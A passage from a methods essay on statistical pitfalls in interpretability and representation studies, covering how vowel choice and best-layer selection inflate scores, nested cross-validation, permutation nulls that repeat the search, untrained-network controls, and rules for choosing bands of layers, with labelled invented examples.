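That analysis concerns the measures. The model ranking was much less fragile, with a correlation of 0.929 between the two distance conventions across all 27 representations. The ranking of languages by their typical score was much less stable, with a correlation of 0.432 and an interval that included zero.

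Even numerical precision can affect a cosine-based result. When two vectors are almost parallel, the cosine distance formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and rounding can distort the smallest distances. Khaous and Wisniewski found this fault in their own code. Recomputing in double precision raised one layer's score from 0.794 to 0.891, although the scores at the layers they reported changed by at most 0.0066.

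Their largest effect came from choosing which vowels to compare, a choice made before any metric is applied. They drew 500 random sets of vowels at each of several sizes from the 28 English categories, and for each set they calculated the gap between one large speech model and one set of spectral features. That gap averages 0.0545. With five vowels per set, the gaps from two random draws differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average gap.

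| Vowels compared | Average gap | Standard deviation between draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

The number of vowels hardly affected the average, but any single result from a small set was unreliable. Five is a realistic number, since Spanish has five vowel categories in this dataset. Restricting the draws to sets as spread out as those of real languages lowered the standard deviation at five vowels, but only to 0.113.

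Changing the metric altered the ranking more than changing the choice of vowels did for a typical vowel inventory, but less for a very small one. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, the RSA and Procrustes rankings on English had a correlation of 0.635. Rankings from two draws of 14 vowels had a correlation of 0.838, which fell to 0.313 with five vowels.

Grouping the vowels differently also affected some representations more than others. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised scores by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations and 0.03 for the six strongest. The merge therefore narrowed a strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts from 0.317 to 0.224, though the model remained well ahead.

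Khaous and Wisniewski also measured how much each choice shifted the gap between pretrained models and spectral features, on the same scale from an untrained network to a perfect match. The choice of vowels, now in sets of 14, shifted the gap by 10.7%, the distance convention by 7.2%, and the choice between averages and medians by 0.8%. These figures can't be strictly ranked because the uncertainty in the first comes from redrawing vowels within English, while that in the other two comes from resampling languages.

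The results on vowel sets and merging come only from English, and they apply most directly where each row of the matrix averages many inputs. In a language-model study, each row is usually a single prompt, so there is nothing to group, but no metric can correct for the researcher's choice of prompts. In the vowel study, a rule for discarding short vowels changed the Polish result from a clear lead for the spectral features (0.047) to almost none (0.002).

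### The best of 25 layers against the only one

Most of the pretrained speech models in the vowel study have 25 layers, while a set of spectral features has only one. Each system is usually reported at its best layer, which compares the highest of 25 noisy scores with a single noisy score. The deep model would therefore tend to score higher even if the two systems were equally good. Gröger and colleagues showed the same effect with pure noise, where the highest CKA between two unrelated artificial networks rose as they added layers.

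Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that picking the best layer inflated the deep models' lead by 5.2% of the 0.498 range between an untrained network and a perfect match, or about 0.026. Layer selection therefore accounts for 46% of the median lead of 0.0564. Reading every model at the same relative depth, near the start of the network, reduced the overall gap by a similar amount, 0.024, with an interval that excluded zero.

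They also report that none of 32 paired comparisons survived the change to a matched depth, but they don't list the comparisons in the main text or the appendices. Comparing eight pretrained models with four unlearned baselines (the three sets of spectral features and the raw formants) would give 32. The claim is hard to reconcile with an appendix's statement that no baseline in speech seriously challenges a model under either protocol. The 46% result is therefore safer to rely on.

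They repeated the test on dSprites, a set of simple images that a program generates from known factors, so the correct distances are exact. Three trained vision models faced four unlearned baselines, making 12 pairs. With each model at its best layer, a baseline was competitive in one pair. At a matched depth, baselines were competitive in five, and raw pixels beat all three models:

| Representation | Best layer | Matched depth | Leave-one-out |
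|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.731 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
| CLIP | 0.649 | 0.466 | 0.561 |
| DINOv2 | 0.629 | 0.448 | 0.530 |
| Raw pixels | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Leave-one-out normally means choosing the layer using all but one of the test conditions and scoring it on the one left out. CLIP and DINOv2 did better this way than at a matched depth, but worse than at their best layers. A matched depth can therefore overcorrect, because it removes the advantage of picking a layer that did well by chance but also penalises a model whose useful layers are at other depths.

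## Nested selection and null tests that repeat the search

The deep speech models in the vowel study looked better partly because researchers could pick the best of 25 layers in each. Reporting the highest score from any search inflates the result in the same way. Nested selection corrects for this by estimating how well the winner will do on new data. A null test that repeats the whole search instead estimates how high the winner would score if there were nothing to find.

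### How far a search inflates the winning score

A measured score is a setting's true score plus an error that depends on the sample. A search picks the highest measured score, so it favours settings with positive errors. On new data the winner has a new error, which averages zero. Selection optimism is therefore the winner's average error on the search data.

Suppose 32 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.85, and their measured AUROCs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.02. The highest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.07, so the winner's measured AUROC would be too high by about 2.07 × 0.02 = 0.04 on average, or 0.89 instead of 0.85.

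Correlation between settings shrinks this figure. An error that all the settings share moves their scores together and averages zero, so only the errors specific to each setting can inflate the winner. If every pair of errors has the same correlation, the result is:

optimism = m × SE × √(1 − correlation)

Here m is the average highest value among that many independent standard normal draws. These are the results for a standard error of 0.02:

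| Correlation between errors | 8 equal settings | 32 equal settings | 640 equal settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Increasing the number of settings from 32 to 640 raises the optimism by half, while increasing their correlation from 0 to 0.9 cuts it by more than two thirds. Searching 32 neighbouring layers can therefore produce less optimism than searching eight unrelated measures.

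Real settings also differ in their true scores. A layer that trails by several standard errors almost never wins, so it adds almost nothing to the optimism. If one layer leads all the others by that much, it wins regardless of the noise, and its score is almost unbiased.

A strong signal also helps because an AUROC varies less from sample to sample as it approaches 1. With 500 examples in each class, its standard error is about 0.018 at an AUROC of 0.5, 0.012 at 0.85 and 0.007 at 0.95. The worst case is a small sample, a weak signal and many largely unrelated settings.

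### A search on pure noise

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) produced something close to that worst case. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 simulated gene measurements per sample. Both classes came from the same distribution, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

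For each dataset, they tuned a classifier by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and trains on the rest, and recorded the error rate of the best tuning value. That error rate averaged 37.8% for a classifier that assigns each sample to the nearer class average, much as the toy team might, and 41.7% for a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes. For both classifiers, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

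Each of those error rates was measured on samples the classifier had not trained on, but the same samples were also used to choose the tuning value. Varma and Simon treat that choice as a form of training. They also cite work on a worse mistake, picking the most informative features using all the data before cross-validating. On pure noise, this can bring the estimated error close to zero. An interpretability team would make the same mistake if it used every example to find the 200 neurons that best separate the classes, then cross-validated a probe on those neurons.

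The problem doesn't depend on the type of classifier. Suppose K settings share the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. If the estimates are independent, at least one falls below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, which is about 97% for five settings.

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) describes the same process, calling it over-fitting in model selection. It shows that low variance in a selection score matters at least as much as lack of bias, because a search can pick a setting that scored well by chance. This can lead to a worse choice of setting as well as an inflated score. On a plateau, it affects only the score: if eight layers are equally good, picking any of them does no harm, but the winner's reported score is still too high.

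### Nested selection step by step

The remedy is to treat the search as part of the training and repeat it inside each training portion:

```
for each outer fold:
    test  = the examples in this fold
    train = all the other examples

    for each setting in the grid:
        inner_score[setting] = cross-validated score, using train only
    chosen = the setting with the highest inner_score

    refit the detector at the chosen setting, using all of train
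    outer_score[fold] = the detector's score on test

report the average outer_score and the setting chosen in each fold
```

The toy team has 500 right and 500 wrong answers. It divides them into five outer folds of 200, with equal numbers of each kind, and sets the first fold aside. It then splits the other 800 answers into four inner parts. For each of the 640 settings, it computes the average right-answer activation from three parts, scores the fourth, and repeats this until every part has served as the fourth. The setting with the highest average wins. The team recomputes the average activation for that setting from all the right answers among the 800 and scores the 200 answers it set aside, once. Then it starts again with the second fold. These invented results show what the team might get:

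| Outer fold | Setting chosen on the other 800 answers | Inner score | Outer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 18, last prompt token, cosine | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | Layer 21, last prompt token, cosine | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Layer 18, last prompt token, cosine | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Layer 17, last prompt token, cosine | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 5 | Layer 20, last prompt token, correlation | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.868 | 0.850 |

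The team should report 0.850. The 0.018 difference between the two averages estimates the selection optimism. The outer scores vary a good deal because each comes from only 200 answers and so has a standard error of nearly 0.03.

The team should calculate an AUROC within each fold and average the five, instead of pooling all 1,000 distances into one ranking. The selected metric may differ between folds, and a cosine distance of 0.3 can't be ranked against a Euclidean distance of 40.

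This takes 5 × 4 × 640 = 12,800 inner scores, but the model processes each answer only once because the team can store the activations. For activation patching, nesting also requires no extra model runs if the team saves the effect of every patch on every prompt.

Varma and Simon tested the nested procedure on the same kind of noise. They left out one sample, tuned the nearest-average classifier on the other 39, and used it to classify the one left out. Repeating this for all 40 samples gave an average error rate of 54.2%, much closer to the true 50% than the original 37.8%. They also ran nested selection with the support vector machine on data in which 10 of the 6,000 genes really differed between the classes. The estimated error was 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%.

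They attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the overestimate on the noise data, where a classifier's true error rate is 50% however many samples it trains on. A likelier cause is that holding out one sample leaves its class outnumbered 19 to 20 in the training data, which biases the classifier slightly towards the other class and so towards the wrong answer. Outer folds with equal numbers from each class, like the toy team's, avoid this.

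Training on less data can still make a nested score too low when there is a real signal. This pessimistic bias can partly cancel the optimistic bias of an ordinary, non-nested search. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which studies models that predict chemical properties, warns against relying on that. The two biases may cancel for one dataset and fold size, but whether they do depends on the data, the method and the number of models in the search.

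### The score belongs to the search procedure

The toy team's 0.850 estimates the score someone would get by running this 640-setting search on about 800 answers and using the winning setting. It can't be the score of any one setting, because the five folds chose four different ones. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same point about cross-validation in general, that the error rate describes the method for building a model, and the models built along the way serve only to estimate it.

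To get a detector it can use, the team runs the search once more on all 1,000 answers. Suppose the search selects layer 18, the last prompt token and cosine distance. The team can expect an AUROC of about 0.85 from this detector, because the procedure that produced it scores about 0.85. But the team hasn't tested that setting on held-out data. To make a claim about layer 18 itself, it has to fix the setting and score it on new answers.

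According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one. Nested selection does both, using different data for each.

The settings chosen across splits show how stable the selection is. In Di Cicco's 50 splits, the inner search chose each of the eight candidate layers at least twice. The average test AUROC of 0.881 is still a fair estimate for the procedure, but a paper that reports only a nested score leaves out how much the choice varied.

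Nesting also can't fix a bad outer split. If the split separates two answers to the same question, the detector may recognise the question, which would make both the inner and outer scores too high.

### Measured optimism in language-model probes

Three 2026 studies of probes compared nested and ordinary selection. All three found small differences, though none measured the optimism of a layer search quite cleanly.

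Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual from false answers, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.952. When they reran the analysis with nested cross-validation, using five outer and three inner folds, the estimates differed from those of ordinary five-fold cross-validation by at most 0.010.

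The formula predicts a small difference here. With about 4,000 answers and an AUROC of 0.94, the standard error is roughly 0.004. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93. Even if those five layers were exactly tied and had independent errors, picking the best one would overstate its AUROC by only about 0.005.

However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of selection. The paper's main method averages the predictions of the five best layers, which it already chose inside the training folds, so some of the 0.010 could come from the change in the number of inner folds. The choice of layer still made more difference than the optimism did, with the last layer averaging 0.918 and the middle layer 0.941.

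In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read properties such as a word's last letter from the activations of 16 models. They scored 12 evenly spaced layers on about 800 examples per task. Depending on the task, the best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the accuracy obtained when the layer was chosen on data separate from the data used to score it. The gap was no larger in deeper models. For comparison, 12 equally good layers with independent errors would give a gap of about 0.028 at an accuracy of 0.6.

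Their selection was not fully nested, as they acknowledge. They divided the words into three folds, A, B and C. To test on A, they chose the layer with the best scores on B and C. But the probe they scored on B was trained on A and C, so the labels in A still had some influence on which layer they chose. If this leak raised the held-out scores, the true optimism is somewhat larger than the published gap.

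*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias of +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large. The main text describes an inner loop that selects both the layer and the number of dimensions the activations are reduced to. But the detailed protocol in the appendix searches only the number of dimensions, with ten options from 1 to 16, and compares that search with ordinary cross-validation at a fixed 8 dimensions.

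The comparison therefore contains no layer search, and its ordinary half contains no search at all. The −0.026 probably means that 8 dimensions was a poor choice for GPT-2-Large. In the paper's separate sweep, that model did best with 3 dimensions (0.791) and worse with 8 (0.741), so a search could improve the score. Neither figure measures how much choosing the layer inflated the AUROCs that Cho and colleagues report for each model's best layer.

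These results suggest that a layer search on hundreds or thousands of examples usually inflates the winner's score by 0.02 or less. That is enough to reverse the order of two neighbouring layers, or of two methods whose scores differ by 0.01, but too little to explain an AUROC of 0.95. Varma and Simon found an average bias of 12.2 percentage points in data with only 40 samples and no signal.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

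Nested selection estimates the size of an effect. To find out whether there is any effect, a researcher can shuffle the labels, so that "right" and "wrong" no longer have anything to do with the activations, and run the whole search again. The highest score from that run shows what the search can produce from noise. Repeating this B times gives the search-aware null, a distribution of winning scores with which to compare the real winner:

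p = (1 + number of shuffled searches that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real search is equally likely to rank anywhere among the B + 1 searches, so a p-value below 0.05 occurs no more than 5% of the time. If 12 of 999 shuffled searches produce a winning score at least as high as the real one, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

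Taking the maximum score across settings in each shuffle accounts for both the number of settings and their correlation. If 640 settings behave like 20 independent ones, the shuffled winners will score only as high as 20 independent settings would. A Bonferroni correction for 640 settings would instead set a threshold of about 0.00008, which would take at least 12,799 shuffles to reach.

Researchers who record the brain's electrical and magnetic activity have used this approach for years, because their data contain a separate comparison for every sensor at every moment. *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (2007) explains that a shuffling test works with any test statistic, so researchers can choose one that deals with the multiple comparisons, such as a maximum.

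Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applied it to a search over 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, counting the embeddings as layer 0. The data were 45 sentence pairs, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." At each layer, Vicidomini subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's, found the main direction of these differences across the training pairs, and used that direction to score the held-out pairs. The highest AUROC was 0.938, at layer 16.

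For the null, Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within each pair, repeated the analysis at all 29 layers, and recorded the highest AUROC. Over 200 repetitions, this maximum averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. None reached 0.938, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

A layer fixed in advance would average about 0.5 on swapped labels, so searching added nearly 0.09. That is the largest optimism measured in any of these language-model studies, and it comes from the smallest dataset. The real score of 0.938 probably includes some optimism too, because Vicidomini says that the choice of layer must use only training data, but defines the tested score as the highest held-out AUROC over all layers. Subtracting 0.09 would probably overcorrect, however. With no signal, all 29 layers have an equal chance of scoring highest and their scores are at their noisiest, while near a real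 peak fewer layers have a chance and the scores vary less. The test is still fair, because the shuffled searches also use the maximum over layers.

The p-value is also a poor measure of the signal's strength. Vicidomini got the same p-value of 0.005 for an AUROC of 0.792 on 250 pairs of harder facts and for 0.638 on 250 pairs from two mixed sources, because 200 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/201. An AUROC of 0.638 would not have been significant on the 45 original pairs, where noise alone exceeded 0.664 in 5% of searches.

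Lee and colleagues also trained probes on random labels and got an average AUROC of 0.500, with a standard deviation of 0.003. This is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but an analysis without any search would give the same average, so the result doesn't show how high the best of 30 layers can score by chance.

### What each shuffle has to repeat

After each shuffle of the labels, the null test has to repeat every step that uses them, including any label-based filtering of prompts, fitting the probe and choosing the setting. The shuffling should also preserve the structure of the data, as Vicidomini's swaps within pairs do.

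In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) measured how often a test gives false positives when it doesn't refit the probe. The probe is used to detect contamination, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It is trained on the model's activations to distinguish the suspect questions from a reference set that the model hasn't seen. In simulations with no contamination, a test that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe unchanged had a false positive rate between 3.0% and 8.7%, compared with the intended 5%. A test that shuffled the labels and refitted the probe had a rate between 2.0% and 2.5%.

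Braun subtracted a baseline to account for possible surface differences, such as style or length, between the suspect and reference questions. To estimate it, Braun split the reference questions into two groups that differed on the surface and trained a probe to separate them. The null test treated this baseline as a known number, although it depended on a random split, and this second omission mattered more than the first. When Braun repeated the split for four sets of deliberately contaminated models, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Including this variance changed the paper's only significant result from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745.

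Refitting every probe for every shuffle sounds expensive: with 32 layers, five folds and 1,000 shuffles, it takes 160,000 fits. Braun avoids nearly all of them by using ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. Its held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels:

predictions = Π × labels

The matrix Π depends on the activations, the folds and the penalty strength, but not on the labels. A researcher can therefore compute it once per layer, and each shuffle then needs only one multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers, with 1,000 questions in each set, take seconds on a laptop. If the labels also help choose the penalty, each shuffle has to repeat that choice, which makes the test slower. This shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its predictions are not linear in the labels.

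### A significant maximum means "somewhere in the grid"

A search-aware null tests the hypothesis that none of the settings carries any signal. Rejecting that hypothesis means that at least one does. In Vicidomini's search, rejection supports the claim that some layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B separates these true and false sentences.

When the null test uses the maximum score, a researcher can usually draw conclusions about individual layers too. With shuffled labels, the best of the 29 layers scored above 0.664 only 5% of the time, so any layer that scores above 0.664 on the real labels probably carries some signal. This doesn't show that layers below the threshold lack signal. The test also doesn't compare layers with each other, so it gives no reason to think that layer 16 is better than layer 15. To show that layer 16 is better, the researcher would have to test the difference between the two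 layers, which can take tens of thousands of examples when they are nearly tied.

Another common test looks for runs of neighbouring settings. It is tempting for layer searches because real signals tend to form plateaus. The researcher picks a cut-off, groups adjacent layers that exceed it, and adds up how far each one exceeds it. The largest total, called the cluster mass, then plays the role of the maximum. Suppose the cut-off is 0.60 and a search gives these AUROCs:

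| Layer | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Excess over 0.60 | – | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.01 | – |

Layers 13 to 18 form a cluster with a mass of 0.54. If shuffled searches almost never produce a mass above 0.20, the cluster is highly significant. But layers 15 to 17 contribute 0.50 of that mass and would have been significant on their own, so the result does not establish that the signal begins at layer 13 and ends at layer 18. Layer 13 may have crossed the cut-off by luck. With a cut-off of 0.70, the same data would have given a cluster from layer 15 to layer 17.

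Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data*, warn brain researchers against this reading. They accept that the method handles multiple comparisons well, but object to using it to determine when an effect starts or stops, because the p-value applies to the cluster as a whole and not to its edges. In a layer search, a significant cluster is therefore evidence of a signal somewhere in the network, but its boundaries only describe one sample.

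### Untrained networks and other controls

Shuffling the labels breaks every connection between them and the activations, including uninteresting ones. Positive film reviews contain different words from negative ones, and different words produce different activations in almost any network. A probe that detects those words will easily outperform one trained on shuffled labels, even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

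*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers passed 300 film-review sentences through this untrained network and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe still predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. The title refers to a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently meaningful brain activity because the analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

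Correcting for multiple comparisons would have removed the false positives in the salmon study, but it doesn't solve this problem. The untrained network's activations do contain information about sentiment, because they preserve information about the words, so it would be a mistake to attribute that information to training.

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with untrained copies of itself, using the same formula for p. They tested each layer of BERT against 20 copies with fresh random weights. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every trained layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the untrained copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the untrained copies.

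The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT's training taught it nothing about sentiment. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails at the 5% level if even one untrained copy matches it. The trained network's advantage also grew towards the later layers, and a test with more copies might have detected it. The positive result for parts of speech is limited too, because a p-value of 0.048 would not be significant at the 5% level after correcting for separate tests of a dozen layers. A test that repeats the search would compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each untrained copy, using at least a hundred copies.

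How much of the network to randomise depends on the claim. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to read the location of named places from Pythia-160M. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The later layers of the trained model passed this test. This supports a narrower claim than a comparison with a fully random network would, namely that the layers add something the embeddings don't already provide.

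Another option is to test how well the label can be predicted without the network. Acharya and colleagues did this instead of running a random-label control. They built simple predictors that use only the word itself, such as its length or the set of letters in it, and required probes to beat the best of them. In one task, the model had to count how often a letter appears in a word. Word length alone predicted the answer with 44% accuracy, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer, because a letter can only appear three times in a fairly long word. Probes beat the best word-only predictor in 2 of the 16 models. After they rebuilt the task to remove these shortcuts, probes beat the best word-only predictor in 14 of 16 models when the prompt included three worked examples.

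Vicidomini dealt with a similar shortcut by ending every sentence with a full stop and taking the activations from that token. At layer 0, before any layer has processed the sentence, a true sentence and its false partner therefore have identical activations, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last token is "star" or "planet", and the average layer-0 AUROC across six models rose to 0.534.

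A shuffling test can fail when the two classes differ on the surface. In Braun's simulations, the suspect and reference questions differed in this way but the data contained no contamination, and a shuffling test of the probe's raw accuracy still gave a significant result every time.

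## How to define a family and test it

Rejecting a search-aware null shows that some setting in the grid carries a signal. To locate the signal more precisely, a researcher has to name a family, such as "the middle layers", and decide which settings belong to it, and that decision adds another fork to the analysis.

### How the rule changes the band

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the same multiple-choice questions in two prompts, one asking for the correct option and the other for the incorrect options. They ended both prompts with the same untrained token and scored how much its activations differed between the prompts at each layer. They kept the layers that scored at least 80% of the highest score, which were layers 11 to 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and 21 to 40 in GLM-4-9B. Swapping the token's activations between the two prompts at those layers changed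 some of the models' answers.

They chose 80% after noticing that plots of the activations showed the clearest separation in layers above that level. They then used the same cutoff for both models and all datasets, and chose the layers using 50 questions that they kept out of the final test. The rule was therefore influenced by data, but not by the test data.

Other researchers define the family differently. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) kept layers that reached 90% of the highest AUROC. Kamiński and colleagues counted layers within 0.02 of the best. Ma and colleagues gave no cutoff for their high-scoring range of about layers 16 to 23, but published the full curve so that readers could tell a broad plateau from a narrow, noisy peak. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which looks for neurons that predict invented references, divides a 64-layer model into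 thirds, a rule that needs no scores.

The toy team's first search, with invented AUROCs for the remaining layers, shows how much the rule matters. Layers 1 to 10 all score below 0.68.

| Layer | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| **Layer** | **22** | **23** | **24** | **25** | **26** | **27** | **28** | **29** | **30** | **31** | **32** |
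| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

| Rule | Lowest AUROC kept | Band | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the highest AUROC | 0.696 | 12–31 | 20 |
| At least 90% of the highest AUROC | 0.783 | 15–25 | 11 |
| At least 90% of the highest lead over 0.5 | 0.833 | 16–22 | 7 |
| Within 0.02 of the highest AUROC | 0.85 | 17–21 | 5 |
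| Middle third of the network | None | 11–21 | 11 |

The widest band has four times as many layers as the narrowest. A paper could call any of them "the middle layers".

A percentage of the highest AUROC is an awkward cutoff because guessing scores 0.5, not 0. If the best layer scored 0.55, the 90% cutoff would be 0.495, and layers that do no better than guessing would qualify. Measuring how far each layer scores above 0.5 avoids this. Gao and colleagues' score is an effect size, which is zero when there is no effect, so a percentage of its maximum makes more sense.

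Every rule tied to the highest score also depends on how much chance raised that score. If layer 18 had scored 0.89 instead of 0.87, the 0.02 margin would have kept only layer 18, even with the other layers' scores unchanged. The 90% rule would have dropped only layers 24 and 25.

The edges of a band can be very uncertain. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) divides networks into groups of layers and estimates the boundaries from 1,000 resamples of the data. In Llama-3-70B, the 95% intervals for the boundaries were 59 to 60 layers wide, about three quarters of the network, while in Qwen1.5-14B their width was close to zero. The paper attributes the wide intervals to gradual transitions between groups, not to a fault in the method. Even so, boundaries this uncertain can't show which layers belong to a family.

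Gao and colleagues' band for Qwen2.5-7B was more stable, although its top layer changed. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 examples with 500 resamples, using two versions of their difference score. The ten highest-scoring layers were exactly layers 11 to 20 under the first version, and nine of those ten plus layer 9 under the second. The top layer was layer 12 under the first version and layer 19 under the second.

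The bands for the two models match less well. Layers 11 to 20 are between 39% and 71% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. Layers 21 to 40 are the second half of GLM-4-9B. Gao and colleagues describe both bands as intermediate layers, but the bands overlap only between about 53% and 71% of depth.

### The model confidence set

Statisticians have developed formal tools for selecting a group instead of a single winner. Four of them could help with layer searches: the model confidence set, stability selection, hierarchical testing and credible sets. Interpretability researchers have used stability selection on neurons, but no published work seems to use any of the four to define a family of layers or token positions.

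Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, wanted to compare economic forecasts without naming a single winner when the data couldn't support one. Their method takes a list of candidates and each candidate's loss, or error, on every example. It then works as follows:

1. Test whether all the remaining candidates have the same expected loss.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the candidate that looks worst and return to step 1.
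3. If the test does not reject it, stop and report the candidates that remain.

Suppose probes at layers 12, 17, 18 and 21 have accuracies of 70%, 80%, 81% and 80%. The first test rejects the hypothesis that all four are equally accurate, so layer 12 is removed. The second test finds no significant difference among the other three, so the set is layers 17, 18 and 21.

If each test uses a 5% significance level and there is enough data, the final set has at least a 95% chance of containing every candidate tied for best. The tests' error rates don't add up, because the procedure stops at the first test that finds no significant difference. With enough data, it removes all the worse candidates first, so it can remove a best candidate only if the next test wrongly finds a difference among the tied candidates.

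Weak data produce a large set, which Hansen and colleagues consider a strength of the method. When they compared 25 models of US interest rates, the data ruled out little except the models that ignored the previous interest rate. If a layer search returned 30 of 32 layers, the team would know its data couldn't separate those 30.

A model confidence set can be narrower than a plateau, though, because with more data it eventually drops any layer that trails the best, even by 0.002. For the same network, a small study could therefore report eight layers and a huge one only one, and both would be correct. The set also covers only the layers the researcher searched. The test needs a loss for every example, so a team using AUROC would have to adapt it.

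### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, start from any method that selects a subset of variables. They run it on about 100 random halves of the data, count how often it selects each variable, and keep those that it selects more often than a cutoff, usually between 60% and 90%. The result comes with a limit on the expected number of irrelevant variables that get through:

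expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2c − 1) × p)

Here p is the number of variables, q is the average number selected from each half, and c is the cutoff. If the toy team kept the ten best of its 640 settings each time, a 90% cutoff would give a limit of 100 / (0.8 × 640), or about 0.2. A 60% cutoff would give a limit of about 0.8.

The limit requires the selection method to do at least as well as random guessing and the irrelevant variables to be exchangeable. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that exchangeability essentially means each irrelevant variable has the same chance of selection. Layers may not meet that condition, because those at the edge of a plateau can be selected more often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the exchangeability assumption is stronger than one would wish, but they found that the limit held well on real data.

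*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) describes a variant that uses both halves of each random split, so the limit holds for any number of splits, even a single one.

Plateaus cause a more serious problem. If eight layers are tied and a search picks one winner, each layer wins about an eighth of the time, so none reaches a 60% cutoff. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) simulated this vote-splitting with 100 variables, ten of which were near-copies of one important hidden variable. Each of the ten predicted better than any other variable in the data, yet they were selected less often than many weaker variables.

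Faletto and Bien group near-copies in advance and count how often the method selects at least one member of each group. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already mentioned this kind of count, and Faletto and Bien proved that it keeps the original guarantees. They then take a weighted average of each group's members, with weights that can depend on how often the method selects each one.

In Di Cicco's 50 splits, no single layer would pass a 60% cutoff, but layers 29 to 33 together would pass with 88%. The guarantee doesn't cover that figure, because the splits used 80% of the data instead of half and nobody fixed the range in advance.

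*BLADE*'s vote over ten runs is similar in spirit, but it has no cutoff and doesn't resample the data.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* applies stability selection to neurons. It fits a regression that tends to select correlated neurons together, which should reduce vote-splitting, and keeps the neurons selected in more than 60% of resamples. The middle third of the layers contained 60.3% of the neurons that predict invented authors, and the first third contained 66.7% of those that predict invented DOIs (the identifiers of online articles). Both figures are well above the 33% expected from an even spread. Neurons for invented titles were only slightly concentrated, with 41.5% in the last third.

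The paper cites Meinshausen and Bühlmann's limit, but it uses bootstrap resamples, which draw examples with replacement. Meinshausen and Bühlmann defined their selection probabilities on half-samples drawn without replacement, though they expected bootstrap resamples to behave much like these.

### Hierarchical testing

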